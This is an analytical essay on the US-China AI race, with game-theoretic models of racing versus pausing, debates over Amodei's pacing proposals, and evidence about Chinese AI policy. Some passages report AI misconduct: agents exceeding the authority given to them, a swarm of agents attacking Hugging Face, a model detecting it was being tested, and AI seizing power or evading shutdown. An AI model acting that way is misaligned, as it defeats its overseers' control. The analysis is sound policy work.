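An AI with the wrong goal could be dangerous even if it did not hate people. More resources help with almost any goal, and an AI that people switch off will usually fail to reach its goal, so it could have reason to gather power and avoid correction. In 2026, laboratories' own AI agents exceeded the authority people had given them.

Experts disagree about how likely a catastrophe is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers thought there was at least an even chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. They also cite Rose Hadshar's review of the evidence, which found it hard to be very confident either that such AI posed a large existential risk or that it posed none.

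Katzke and Futerman argue that if strong AI would give a state a decisive advantage, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely, though they take no position on the overall probability. An AI able to overwhelm every foreign army could also overwhelm its owner's. The risk would be higher because a decisive lead probably requires very rapid progress, and methods that controlled last month's system might not work on this month's. If AI research ran four times faster than today, safety researchers would face a year's worth of changes every three months.

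The AI might not be worse, because a state could gain its advantage from AI that only designs weapons, while people check the designs and decide what to build. Such an AI would have fewer ways to harm its owner than one that ran the army. But checking takes time, and a government that expected to lose everything by coming second would be tempted to check less.

Haste can also directly reduce safety work by leaving less time for it, diverting researchers and chips from it, and making it harder for American and Chinese scientists to work together. Brundage thinks commercial competition is already having this effect. In 2025, AI companies typically reported that outside experts had tested new models for a few days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies had sometimes held back a finished model for many months. He accepts that better procedures explain part of the change, but argues that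 if they explained all of it, companies would be fixing more known faults before release. Instead, OpenAI had to withdraw a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users.

This evidence comes from companies competing for customers, and a government could require them to slow down. However, Brundage notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each had a policy that allowed it to relax its safeguards if competitors relaxed theirs. A government that thought the first state to build superintelligence would dominate the rest might want a similar exception.

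Aschenbrenner argues that the danger is a reason to race, because a state with a comfortable lead can use part of it to make its AI safe. A state eight months ahead could pause for six months and still finish first. But if the safety work took a year, the state would have to choose between safety and winning. Rendall and colleagues add that his plan assumes a government that wants to use its lead this way, and they see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

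A large lead would also make preventive war more tempting for the rival. In a close race, the follower might keep trying to win, but a pause would put either side at risk of losing. Aschenbrenner's plan works only if the lead is long enough for safety work and China does not attack during those months.

His best reply is that AI could do safety research too. Thousands of automated researchers might find in weeks what would take people years, so even a short pause could be very valuable if people could trust the results. If the automated researchers had the wrong goals, their assurances would be worth little, and checking their work would again take time.

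A government might knowingly accept a high risk. Before the first nuclear test, some scientists worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. According to Hendrycks and colleagues, the physicist Arthur Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. They fear that officials in an AI race might accept a risk of 10 percent or more, which is more than 30,000 times Compton's limit, because losing to a rival would seem worse.

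The danger also grows with the number of projects, since a single reckless one may be enough. Suppose five projects each had a 10 percent chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe. If their mistakes were independent, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one project made this mistake.

Rivals could reduce this risk without ending their competition. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about locks that help prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues argue that states should likewise share ways of controlling AI, since none would benefit if a rival lost control. This is a good idea where the methods only make AI safer, but some also make AI more useful, and a racing government would be reluctant to share those.

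### Concentration of power at home

Racing could endanger a state's own democracy even if the state avoided war and kept control of its AI. American supporters of a race usually say it is needed to defend democracy against authoritarian rule. Katzke and Futerman reply that an AI able to defeat every foreign power would also give whoever controlled it enormous power at home. The controller might be a company, a project leader or a small part of the national security establishment.

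A dictator today needs soldiers to follow orders, officials to run the state and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. AI that replaced them would remove this check. Nuclear weapons did not create the same problem, because a leader who has them still needs people to collect taxes and arrest opponents.

One safeguard would be to build AI that refuses illegal orders, as soldiers are supposed to. Someone would have to decide which orders the AI treats as illegal, and others would need a way to check that nobody had secretly changed its instructions. A country could also divide control among several institutions, or give courts and legislatures their own AI systems. Katzke and Futerman doubt that a race would leave enough time or openness for such arrangements. They also suggest that superintelligence might be incompatible with democracy however carefully people built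 it.

This broader claim is speculative and would apply to slow development too. Racing adds danger through haste and secrecy. Congress and the public cannot supervise a project they know little about, and the argument that China is months away can justify putting off supervision until the race is won, when it may be too late.

An American who accepted all this might still reasonably prefer the risk of abuse by an American government to domination by a foreign one. But the case for racing is weaker than it would be if the choice were simply between freedom and tyranny, because unaccountable rule could follow whether the country won or lost. The risk at home would depend on the safeguards in place before it won.

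### Could faster progress be safer?

But Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, argues in Perry World House's volume that the greatest danger lies in the uncertain period before AGI arrives, when states do not know what their rivals can do or intend. Shortening that period could be safer.

Kreps's argument starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's attempt to protect itself frightens another into arming. Uncertainty makes this worse, because states that cannot tell whether a new capability is defensive tend to assume it is not. She points to the period from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. AI could be harder to judge than nuclear weapons, because satellite images can show how many missile silos a state has but not how good an AI program is.

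AGI itself could help, in her view, because governments could use it to predict how a blockade or sanctions would affect other countries, and how a rival might interpret a military exercise. Rivals could each build their own system and agree on common ways of testing the forecasts. If their systems gave similar warnings, the two sides would be less likely to end up in a war that neither wanted.

Kreps adds the condition that governments must be able to follow each other's progress, for example through published test results, the size of training runs and the electricity that data centres use. She acknowledges that a state that reveals its progress could lose out to one that does not. A race for a decisive advantage would make that problem worse, because each side would have more to gain from secrecy.

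Even full openness might not prevent war if the advantage were decisive. A rival that learned for certain that the United States was six months from being able to disarm it would have a stronger reason to attack than one that was still guessing. A government may hold back partly because it is unsure whether superintelligence is possible. Openness is much more reassuring if it shows that neither side is close to being able to disarm the other.

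Kreps argues for speed but not for a race to dominate, since she wants governments to treat AGI as shared infrastructure rather than a secret weapon for whoever gets there first. Her case for speed depends on how long the uncertain period would otherwise last. She expects full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, which leaves plenty of time for misunderstandings. Brundage expects AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. If he is right, the uncertain period will be short anyway, and going faster would mostly reduce the time left to make the systems safe.

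## Is racing rational if the prize might be decisive?

Racing can be the best choice for each state even if it leaves all of them worse off. Whether it is the best choice depends on how a government ranks the possible outcomes, especially how bad it would be to hold back while a rival raced. Someone who believes there will be a single winner will rank that outcome among the worst.

### The prisoner's dilemma and the trust dilemma

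Supporters of racing usually describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate it with the payoffs below. Each number is the outcome's value to the state making the choice.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
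| **State races** | 4 | 2 |

Racing earns a state 4 instead of 3 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival races. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had held back.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower two of the payoffs. When both states race, each gets 1 instead of 2, because a race makes a catastrophe more likely. This makes the race worse for both but no easier to avoid, since a state that holds back while the other races still gets 0. A state that races alone gets 3 instead of 4, because the first state to build AGI might not gain a decisive advantage. Racing alone is then worth the same as mutual restraint.

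Racing is no longer strictly dominant if it only ties with restraint when the rival holds back. It is still weakly dominant, because it beats restraint when the rival races. A government with any doubt at all about whether its rival will hold back should therefore still race.

The game becomes a trust dilemma only if racing alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Each side then prefers restraint if it expects restraint, and races only from fear that the other will. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum get there by raising mutual restraint from 3 to 5, while racing alone stays at 3:

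| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 5 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

Each state now does best by doing what it expects the other to do. If we take the numbers literally, holding back is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also hold back is above one in three. If mutual restraint were worth only 3.5, that chance would have to be above two in three. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their numbers means much, so they have shown that a trust dilemma is possible but not how much trust restraint would require.

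The stated reason for the higher payoff is that cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks of AI. This is convincing for cooperation, because two states that share safety research and check each other's compliance get benefits that a race would deny them. It is less convincing for deterrence, which mainly makes racing less attractive.

But a penalty for racing could also change the game. In the original prisoner's dilemma, a penalty of more than 1 would make racing alone worse than mutual restraint, and a penalty of more than 2 would make restraint the best choice whatever the rival did. The penalty would have to deter even a state that expected to dominate everyone soon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest severe economic sanctions as a starting point, but admit there are few concrete proposals for enforcement.

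They do not say what a state should do if it is certain that its rival will race, partly because human extinction might be much worse than domination by a rival. If a race by both states were worth −1, a state would do better to hold back even if its rival were sure to race.

The tables also leave out how each state's choice affects the other's. A state that starts racing gives its rival a reason to race, so a government that thinks a race is inevitable can cause one by acting on that belief. A state that holds back can still try to persuade its rival not to race, for example by offering an agreement.

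### Trading safety for speed

Governments and companies can also race while taking some precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how many precautions they would give up.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

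A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". When e is 0, the team does not mind who wins. When e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, which is roughly how a government would see losing if it thought the winner would dominate everyone else.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ. Winning in this way is worth about s − Δ to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI will work as intended. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower will therefore cut its precautions and overtake the leader if

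s − Δ > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > Δ / e

To stay ahead, the leader has to lower its own safety level until the follower no longer gains by overtaking it. That happens at

s = Δ / e

If Δ is at least as large as e, the leader can choose complete safety.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so the probability of disaster is 80 percent. Lowering enmity to 0.5 raises the safety level to 0.4 and reduces the probability to 60 percent, with the same lead, technology and team abilities. Persuading two governments that the loser will lose everything raises enmity, so it makes the race more dangerous even if the claim is false.

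Armstrong and colleagues also reached a conclusion that surprised them. According to their abstract, the danger increases the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities. Their formulas support only part of this. For two teams whose capabilities are random numbers between 0 and 1, the formulas give these average probabilities of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
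|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

Complete ignorance is the safest condition in both columns. But once teams know their own capability, learning each other's makes no difference when enmity is 1 and reduces the danger when enmity is 0.5. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge in the body of the paper that public information is sometimes safer than private information.

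The formula for the leader's safety level shows why information can either raise or lower the risk of disaster. If both teams learn that they are almost level, the gap between them, Δ, is close to 0, and so is the leader's safety level. If they learn that the leader is 0.6 ahead, the probability of disaster at an enmity of 1 is 40 percent, which is lower than under complete ignorance. Information raises the risk on average because close races are more common. Only a quarter of random pairs of teams are more than 0.5 apart.

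This complicates Kreps's argument that governments should be able to follow each other's progress. Published test results might calm two states if one is clearly ahead, but make both more reckless if they are nearly level.

With full information and an enmity of 1, increasing the number of teams from two to five also raises the average probability of disaster from 67 to 83 percent.

The model may exaggerate how reckless states would be at an enmity of 1, where a disaster is no worse than a rival's victory. At that level, the follower would rather build an AI with a 99 percent chance of causing a disaster than accept certain defeat. A government that expected to die in the disaster might choose differently. The teams in the model also have no way to agree to stop.

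### When would a moratorium serve both states?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, allow loss of control to be worse than defeat even when the winner takes everything. Their paper has not been through peer review, and two of its authors work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or pause, and the best choice depends on four variables:

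- **The capability gap (Δ)** is how far one state is ahead.
- **The winner's advantage (W)** is how much better it is to win than to lose when nothing goes wrong. It runs from 0 to 1, where 1 means that the winner takes everything.
- **The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C)** is how bad it would be to lose control, on a scale where a safe victory is worth 1.
- **Technological uncertainty (σ)** is how weakly the capability gap determines who wins.

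Roussel and colleagues use surveys of AI researchers to set the chance of catastrophe at 15 percent if the winner is a state that races, and they set it at zero if the winner is a state that pauses. But racing improves a state's odds of winning. When the two states are equally capable and σ is 0.1, a state that races against a pausing rival wins about 82 percent of the time.

The formulas in the paper's appendix give the following payoffs for equally capable states when the winner takes everything. Being dominated by the other state is worth 0.

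| Cost of losing control (C) | Both pause | Race alone | Both race | Pause alone | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.28 | 0.06 | Race, whatever the rival does |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | −0.03 | −0.19 | Do what the rival does |
| 10 | 0.50 | −0.53 | −1.08 | −1.04 | Pause, whatever the rival does |

The same two states can therefore be in a prisoner's dilemma, a trust dilemma or no dilemma, depending on how bad they think it would be to lose control of the AI.

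More generally, let P be a state's chance of winning if both states pause. Pausing is then its best reply to a rival that pauses when

C ≥ W(1 − P)(1 − exp(−0.15/σ)) / 0.15 − 1

and its best reply to a rival that races when

C ≥ 0.85W(1 − P)(exp(0.15/σ) − 1) / 0.15 − 1

A moratorium is stable if the first condition holds for both states. If the second also holds for both, neither state has to trust the other.

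For the equally capable states in the table, a moratorium becomes stable when C reaches about 1.6, and pausing becomes the best choice whatever the rival does when C reaches about 8.9. If the winner's advantage is 0.7 instead of 1, these thresholds fall to 0.8 and 5.9. So doubt about whether the prize is decisive makes restraint more rational, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue. Doubling σ while keeping the winner's advantage at 1 lowers the thresholds to 0.8 and 2.2, because a state gains less from racing when the outcome depends more on luck.

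A mutual pause is harder to achieve when the states are unequal. Suppose one is ahead by 0.2, which gives it an 88 percent chance of winning if both pause. Once C is above about 1.4, the leader should pause even if the follower races, since it would still win 62 percent of the time. But the follower should join the pause only if C is above about 3.6. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower races, which Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion".

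The follower may be less of an obstacle than this suggests. In the formulas, one state still wins when both pause, so the "moratorium" is a careful race. A follower with a 12 percent chance of winning that race expects to be dominated, so it might much prefer a ban under which nobody built superintelligence.

The leader could also offer the follower something in return. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *IAEA Solution*, model a bargain in which the follower agrees not to pursue one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. If the leader breaks its promise, the follower can resume racing. They find that when being first is very valuable, the two can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. This may be because a follower close behind has too good a chance of winning to give up, while the leader would have little reason to worry if a follower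 far behind resumed racing.

The appeal of a moratorium also depends on how much risk racing adds. If racing carried a 5 percent risk of catastrophe instead of 15, and precautions slowed a state down correspondingly less, equally capable states would need a C of about 2.9, instead of 1.6, to favor a moratorium. A government that trusted its engineers to keep the risk low would therefore be harder to persuade to join one.

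Roussel and colleagues think that governments increasingly see loss of control as damaging. They point to a 2023 open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, a declaration by 28 countries the same year, and the government AI safety institutes that followed. These are signs of concern, but they do not show that any major government thinks losing control would be much worse than losing the race. Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down* that in September 2026 President Trump opposed calls to slow AI development on the grounds that the United States must not lose its lead over China.

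### The case for seeking a lead

A government may want an agreement but have no reason yet to expect one. Dario Amodei of Anthropic makes the best-known case for getting ahead in AI in the meantime. His essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposed that a coalition of democracies, an "entente", use a lead in AI to gain military superiority and offer other countries a share of the benefits. He told ChinaTalk that very powerful AI would be like adding a country of 10 million people who could all win a Nobel Prize in any field.

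Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, puts much more weight on slowing down. He thinks AI has been advancing drastically faster since the summer because it increasingly helps to build its successors. He also worries that a more capable version of the swarm of OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face could cause catastrophic damage. He argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because trying to make that era's models safe was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are much more informative, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

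Amodei thinks democracies can slow AI development only by as much as they are ahead. If they slow down more, he expects projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party to overtake them. Those projects would take the risks that American companies had avoided, and even if they kept control of their AI, they could use it to dominate democracies militarily. He therefore wants democracies to have the largest possible lead. According to *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* in The Indian Express, he supports export restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment, better protection against model theft, and measures against unauthorised distillation.

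This is a better argument than the simple case for racing because, as in Aschenbrenner's plan, the leader would use the time its lead provides to be cautious. It also fits the model in *Racing to the Precipice*, where, at an enmity of 1, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.5 cuts the probability of disaster from 80 to 50 percent without either side having to trust the other.

Amodei is also right that holding back alone does not remove the danger of losing control, since a rival's AI could escape too. In the table based on Roussel and colleagues' formulas, pausing alone is barely better than joining the race even when C is 10.

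In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Tegmark considers the entente strategy fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests, whatever one's ethical or geopolitical preferences. Bauschard accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but says that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. China would need a specific ability that American defences could not counter, such as a way to disable weapons by hacking, and a higher general ranking would not be enough.

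Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's warning that AI could escape human control while imagining it as an obedient tool of the Chinese government. This is partly unfair, since Amodei says Chinese projects would face the same risk and considers domination as the outcome if they avoid it. But the more likely China is to lose control of its AI, the less likely it is to use that AI to dominate anyone, and the more both countries would gain from an agreement.

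Seeking a lead can also make an agreement harder to reach. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the security dilemma. China's leaders cannot easily tell whether the United States wants a lead in order to slow down or to win. If they assume it wants to win, racing becomes their best response even in a trust dilemma.

Amodei's plan includes coordinating with authoritarian governments, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he supports working with China on AI safety while keeping the export controls. A lead might give China a reason to negotiate. But the United States would have to convince China that it would use the extra time to make AI safer, and Amodei's insistence that authoritarian states must not build AI first makes that harder.

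### Would a leader spend its lead on caution?

Amodei's argument depends on the leader slowing down. Qian doubts that the United States would ever feel far enough ahead to do so. She thinks American anxiety about China comes partly from mistaking its ambitions for achievements and its resources for useful capabilities. If so, a larger lead on tests of AI models might not reassure anyone, because people could always point to Chinese factories, electricity or some secret advantage.

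Rodriguez, in *China's AI runs on American chips*, quotes David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, as saying that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China" and that every month therefore counted. On this view, the United States cannot give up any of its lead to be more cautious. A 14-month lead would leave more room for caution, but an official who thought the winner would take everything could still say that every month counted.

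AI companies have sometimes slowed down. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and told OpenAI that they could not determine whether it was safe. OpenAI released it anyway. The delay must have been expensive, but the release suggests that a company may use extra time to look for a problem and then go ahead without solving it.

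Amodei says his company, Anthropic, has several times given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. In November 2026, Anthropic made new commitments, including a trial 14-day waiting period before it uses a more capable model to help build later ones. Amodei suggests that legislation start with a waiting period of 60 to 90 days.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates how much time such measures would gain. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*. The estimates are medians from a forecasting model and are very uncertain.

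| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Lifland also estimates that postponing a single pretraining run by six weeks, while other research continues, would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though the model may slightly underestimate the delay. Even the longest delay in the table is much shorter than the year or two that Amodei thinks would greatly reduce the risk.

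Part of the difficulty is that an American AI company's nearest competitor is usually another American company, perhaps only weeks behind. If OpenAI slowed down for six months, the United States might still be ahead of China, but OpenAI would probably lose customers and researchers to Anthropic or Google. Amodei therefore proposes that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and he acknowledges that some of this would need government support because of legal obstacles.

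People disagree even more about how much time safety requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei mostly asserts rather than argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead. He therefore thinks the United States should pause AI research as soon as possible and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. The United States should resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, he thinks, and then as slowly as it could without losing.

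A somewhat larger lead might provide most of the time needed if Amodei is right about how much that is. If Lifland is right, no realistic lead would be enough, and widening it helps only if it makes an agreement more likely.

Slowing down might also shrink the lead less than both sides tend to assume. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that China is about six or seven months behind and would be 13 or 14 months behind if it could not follow the United States so closely. If American companies kept new models private for an extra six months, Chinese companies would go roughly six months without new American models to learn from, and the true gap might hardly change.

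Keeping models private, though, would give American companies more time for testing without slowing their internal progress, so it would not prevent an accident with a model they were already using. Limiting the companies' computing power would slow that progress. ChinaTalk expects this to reduce the American lead, but probably not eliminate it.

If that is right, the payoff for holding back alone should be higher than the 0 in the payoff tables. In the versions where the payoff is 1 when both states race, raising the payoff for holding back alone to 1.5 would make restraint the better choice even against a rival that kept racing. But this depends on the follower needing the leader's help. A Chinese laboratory with enough chips and its own automated researchers could keep going at full speed while the United States slowed down.

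## Are the United States and China in fact racing for it?

American officials often say that the United States is in an AI race with China, and companies in the two countries do compete. But there is little public evidence that China's government is trying to build superintelligence before anyone else. The American government has not publicly launched such a crash programme either, although one of its advisory commissions asked for one in 2024.

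### How the race entered American policy

| Date | Document or statement | Aim or message |
|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | China's New Generation AI Development Plan | Make China a world leader in AI by 2030 |
| November 2024 | Report to Congress by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission | Fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI |
| July 2025 | The White House's AI Action Plan, titled "Winning the Race" | Achieve "global dominance" in AI |
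| November 2025 | Executive Order 14363 | Use AI to speed up scientific research |
| September 2026 | President Trump's slogan | "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" |

China's 2017 plan was mostly industrial policy. One of its targets was a core AI industry worth more than 1 trillion yuan, then about $150 billion, by 2030. But American technology and defence circles took it as a challenge, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. In a sponsored article in *The Atlantic*, the defence contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS described a contest at least as important as the space race.

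At first, official American policy aimed mainly to keep a technological lead. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. After the release, Transformer reports, some officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly and would give lasting dominance to whoever built it first.

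Paul Triolo, a consultant who follows China's chip industry, writes in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* that researchers first proposed controlling computing power to prevent the misuse of AI in general. Around 2021 and 2022, he writes, attention in Washington moved to China and what it might do if it reached AGI first.

The idea had less effect on spending. In January 2025, Katzke and Futerman wrote that the commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project had not yet significantly influenced American military or industrial policy. The dominant view was still that the United States should keep a general technological advantage over China.

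The AI Action Plan made it official US policy to race for "the largest AI ecosystem" rather than for strong AI. The plan opens by saying that whoever has that ecosystem will set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits, as quoted in Homeland Security News Wire's *The AI Race Isn't Real*. The Nation's *The Great AI Grift* says the plan's main aims were to build more AI infrastructure, get the rest of the world to use American technology and keep "woke" AI out of government.

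Critics often read more into the plan than that. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the plan treats AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* likewise says American strategy assumes that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage. The plan's title and talk of dominance encourage that reading. But a country could set global standards and sell the most AI without being able to disarm its rivals.

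Executive Order 14363 launched the Genesis Mission, in which the Department of Energy is to combine government data and supercomputers into an AI platform for scientists. The order compares the mission's urgency to the Manhattan Project's, but it does not set a goal of building AGI before China.

Trump's slogan is closer to the winner-take-all framing, though he did not explain what the winner would gain. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) explains that he dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and calls the whole technology "super intelligence". So an American official who claims to lead the world in superintelligence may only mean that American companies have the best current models.

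The administration has not always behaved as if the first superintelligence would decide everything. It allowed Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Rendall and colleagues take this as a sign that the United States was not consistently racing. In *The AI Race With China Is a Lie*, Woodhouse notes that David Sacks warned about losing to China while arguing that Nvidia should be free to sell Chinese companies all but its latest chips.

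That combination makes little sense if the first superintelligence would let its builder dominate the world, but more sense if the United States is competing for market share, since Chinese companies that buy American chips have less reason to buy from Huawei. American policy moved closer to a race for capability in November 2026, when the United States began restricting Chinese companies' use of advanced chips abroad.

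### What China appears to want

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the University of Cambridge, is the best-known critic of the idea that China is racing to superintelligence. In an essay for The Wire China, he and the researcher Kristy Loke argue that most of China's influential policy advisers do not expect AGI soon and see today's methods as a promising step towards it, but probably not enough to reach it. China's top leaders have not made AGI a national target, and it is unclear whether they want it.

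China's leaders clearly want people and businesses to use AI. The government's "AI+" initiative is meant to spread it through the economy, partly to make China less dependent on cheap exports. In August 2025, the State Council set targets of more than 70 percent adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. A government that expected a superintelligence to decide the contest within a few years would have little reason to make adoption its main goal.

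Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke also found no sign that China is investing heavily in a Manhattan Project for AI. In April 2025 China passed a law promising stronger rights for private businesses, which suggests looser state control rather than a government takeover of AI research. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country has imposed the kind of secrecy and technology controls used in the nuclear arms race.

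Chinese AI companies mostly seem focused on winning customers. According to The Cipher Brief's *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, Zhipu, now called Z.ai, earns more than 60 percent of its revenue by installing AI for other businesses. MiniMax earns about 70 percent of its revenue from customers abroad. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models to attract customers to its cloud computing service.

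China's open models are good evidence of its companies' present strategy, but weaker evidence of what those companies would do with a superintelligence. Giving away model weights would be an odd way to seek a monopoly on powerful AI, but it makes sense for a company that is behind and wants to win users and reduce the leader's income. That company could stop releasing its weights once it caught up.

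Chinese officials and scientists also talk about safety. In February 2025, leading Chinese specialists launched a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes, with government support. A year later, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences under the headline "Better slow than sorry". State media would probably not have published it if the government found the view unacceptable. But a country that is behind has an interest in persuading the leader to slow down.

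### The evidence that China is racing

Some Chinese companies say they want to build AGI or superintelligence. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the ultimate goal was a superintelligence able to improve itself. Alibaba had already promised to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI and cloud computing over three years.

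These statements contradict any claim that only Americans are interested in superintelligence, but they do not show that the Chinese state wants to use it to dominate other countries. Wu was also speaking at a conference for customers of Alibaba's cloud service, so the objection that American executives make predictions with something to sell applies to him too.

The Chinese state has also sometimes shown an interest in AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* and told officials to guard against the risks. The Chinese phrase can mean "artificial general intelligence" or simply "general-purpose AI".

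State money is also available. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* cites a 1 trillion yuan investment announced by the state-owned Bank of China. The plan covers the whole AI supply chain, from chips to robots, over five years. That comes to about $27 billion a year, a quarter of what private investors put into American AI in 2024. This is serious industrial policy, but a government that thought its survival depended on being first would probably spend much more.

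China may also be holding back because it cannot buy enough advanced chips for a crash programme. Liang said in 2024 that DeepSeek's main problem was the American chip ban, not money. The government might sensibly concentrate on adoption until China can make its own chips. If so, its priorities could change once those chips improve.

A secret programme is possible too, since the American public knew nothing about the original Manhattan Project. But a large Chinese project would be about as hard to hide from foreign spies as an American one.

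Kyle Chan of Brookings told Congress that China was "running several different AI races" (Capelouto 2026, *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*). That fits the evidence better than saying that China is racing to superintelligence or that it is not racing at all. Some Chinese companies want AGI, while the government mainly wants widespread use of AI and a domestic chip industry. In late 2026, Rendall and colleagues still concluded that China did not appear determined to reach superintelligence first.

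Whether China is racing matters most for the claim that the United States has to race because China already is. It matters less for Amodei's case for keeping a lead, because Chinese companies could overtake American ones that slowed down even if nobody in Beijing was trying to dominate the world.

### Who promoted the race story

*When the Chips Are Down* (April 2026), by Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lu, Snell and Hashim, examines how American technology companies and their allies used the race. According to one of the four, writing in Transformer, the main finding was that the industry used the threat from China to argue for several different policies, including looser regulation, military contracts and export controls.

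As early as 2018, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. He was testifying after a scandal over Facebook users' data. Later, the software companies Palantir and Scale AI urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The Pentagon's AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large government contracts.

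The day after attending Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang also co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which warns about the dangers of racing for a strategic monopoly.

Aschenbrenner also had a financial reason to promote the race. Shortly after publishing *Situational Awareness*, he started a hedge fund that invested mainly in energy, chips and data centres. According to *La nueva Guerra Fría y la impunidad de las élites tecnológicas*, an opinion article in the Uruguayan newspaper la diaria, the fund had grown to $45 billion before it collapsed in July 2026, when a cheap model from the Chinese company Moonshot sent AI shares down. However, someone who sincerely expected superintelligence soon might have made the same investments.

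Companies have continued to use the argument. In 2025 OpenAI asked for relief from state laws, arguing that China could benefit if American companies had to comply with them. According to Capelouto, *Wired* reported that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, calls the arms-race framing a "critical asset" for American AI companies.

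This evidence shows that companies used the story and often benefited from the policies they supported, but it is much weaker evidence that the story caused those policies. ChatGPT's success and the use of drones in Ukraine would have given the Pentagon reasons to spend more on AI even if no company had mentioned China.

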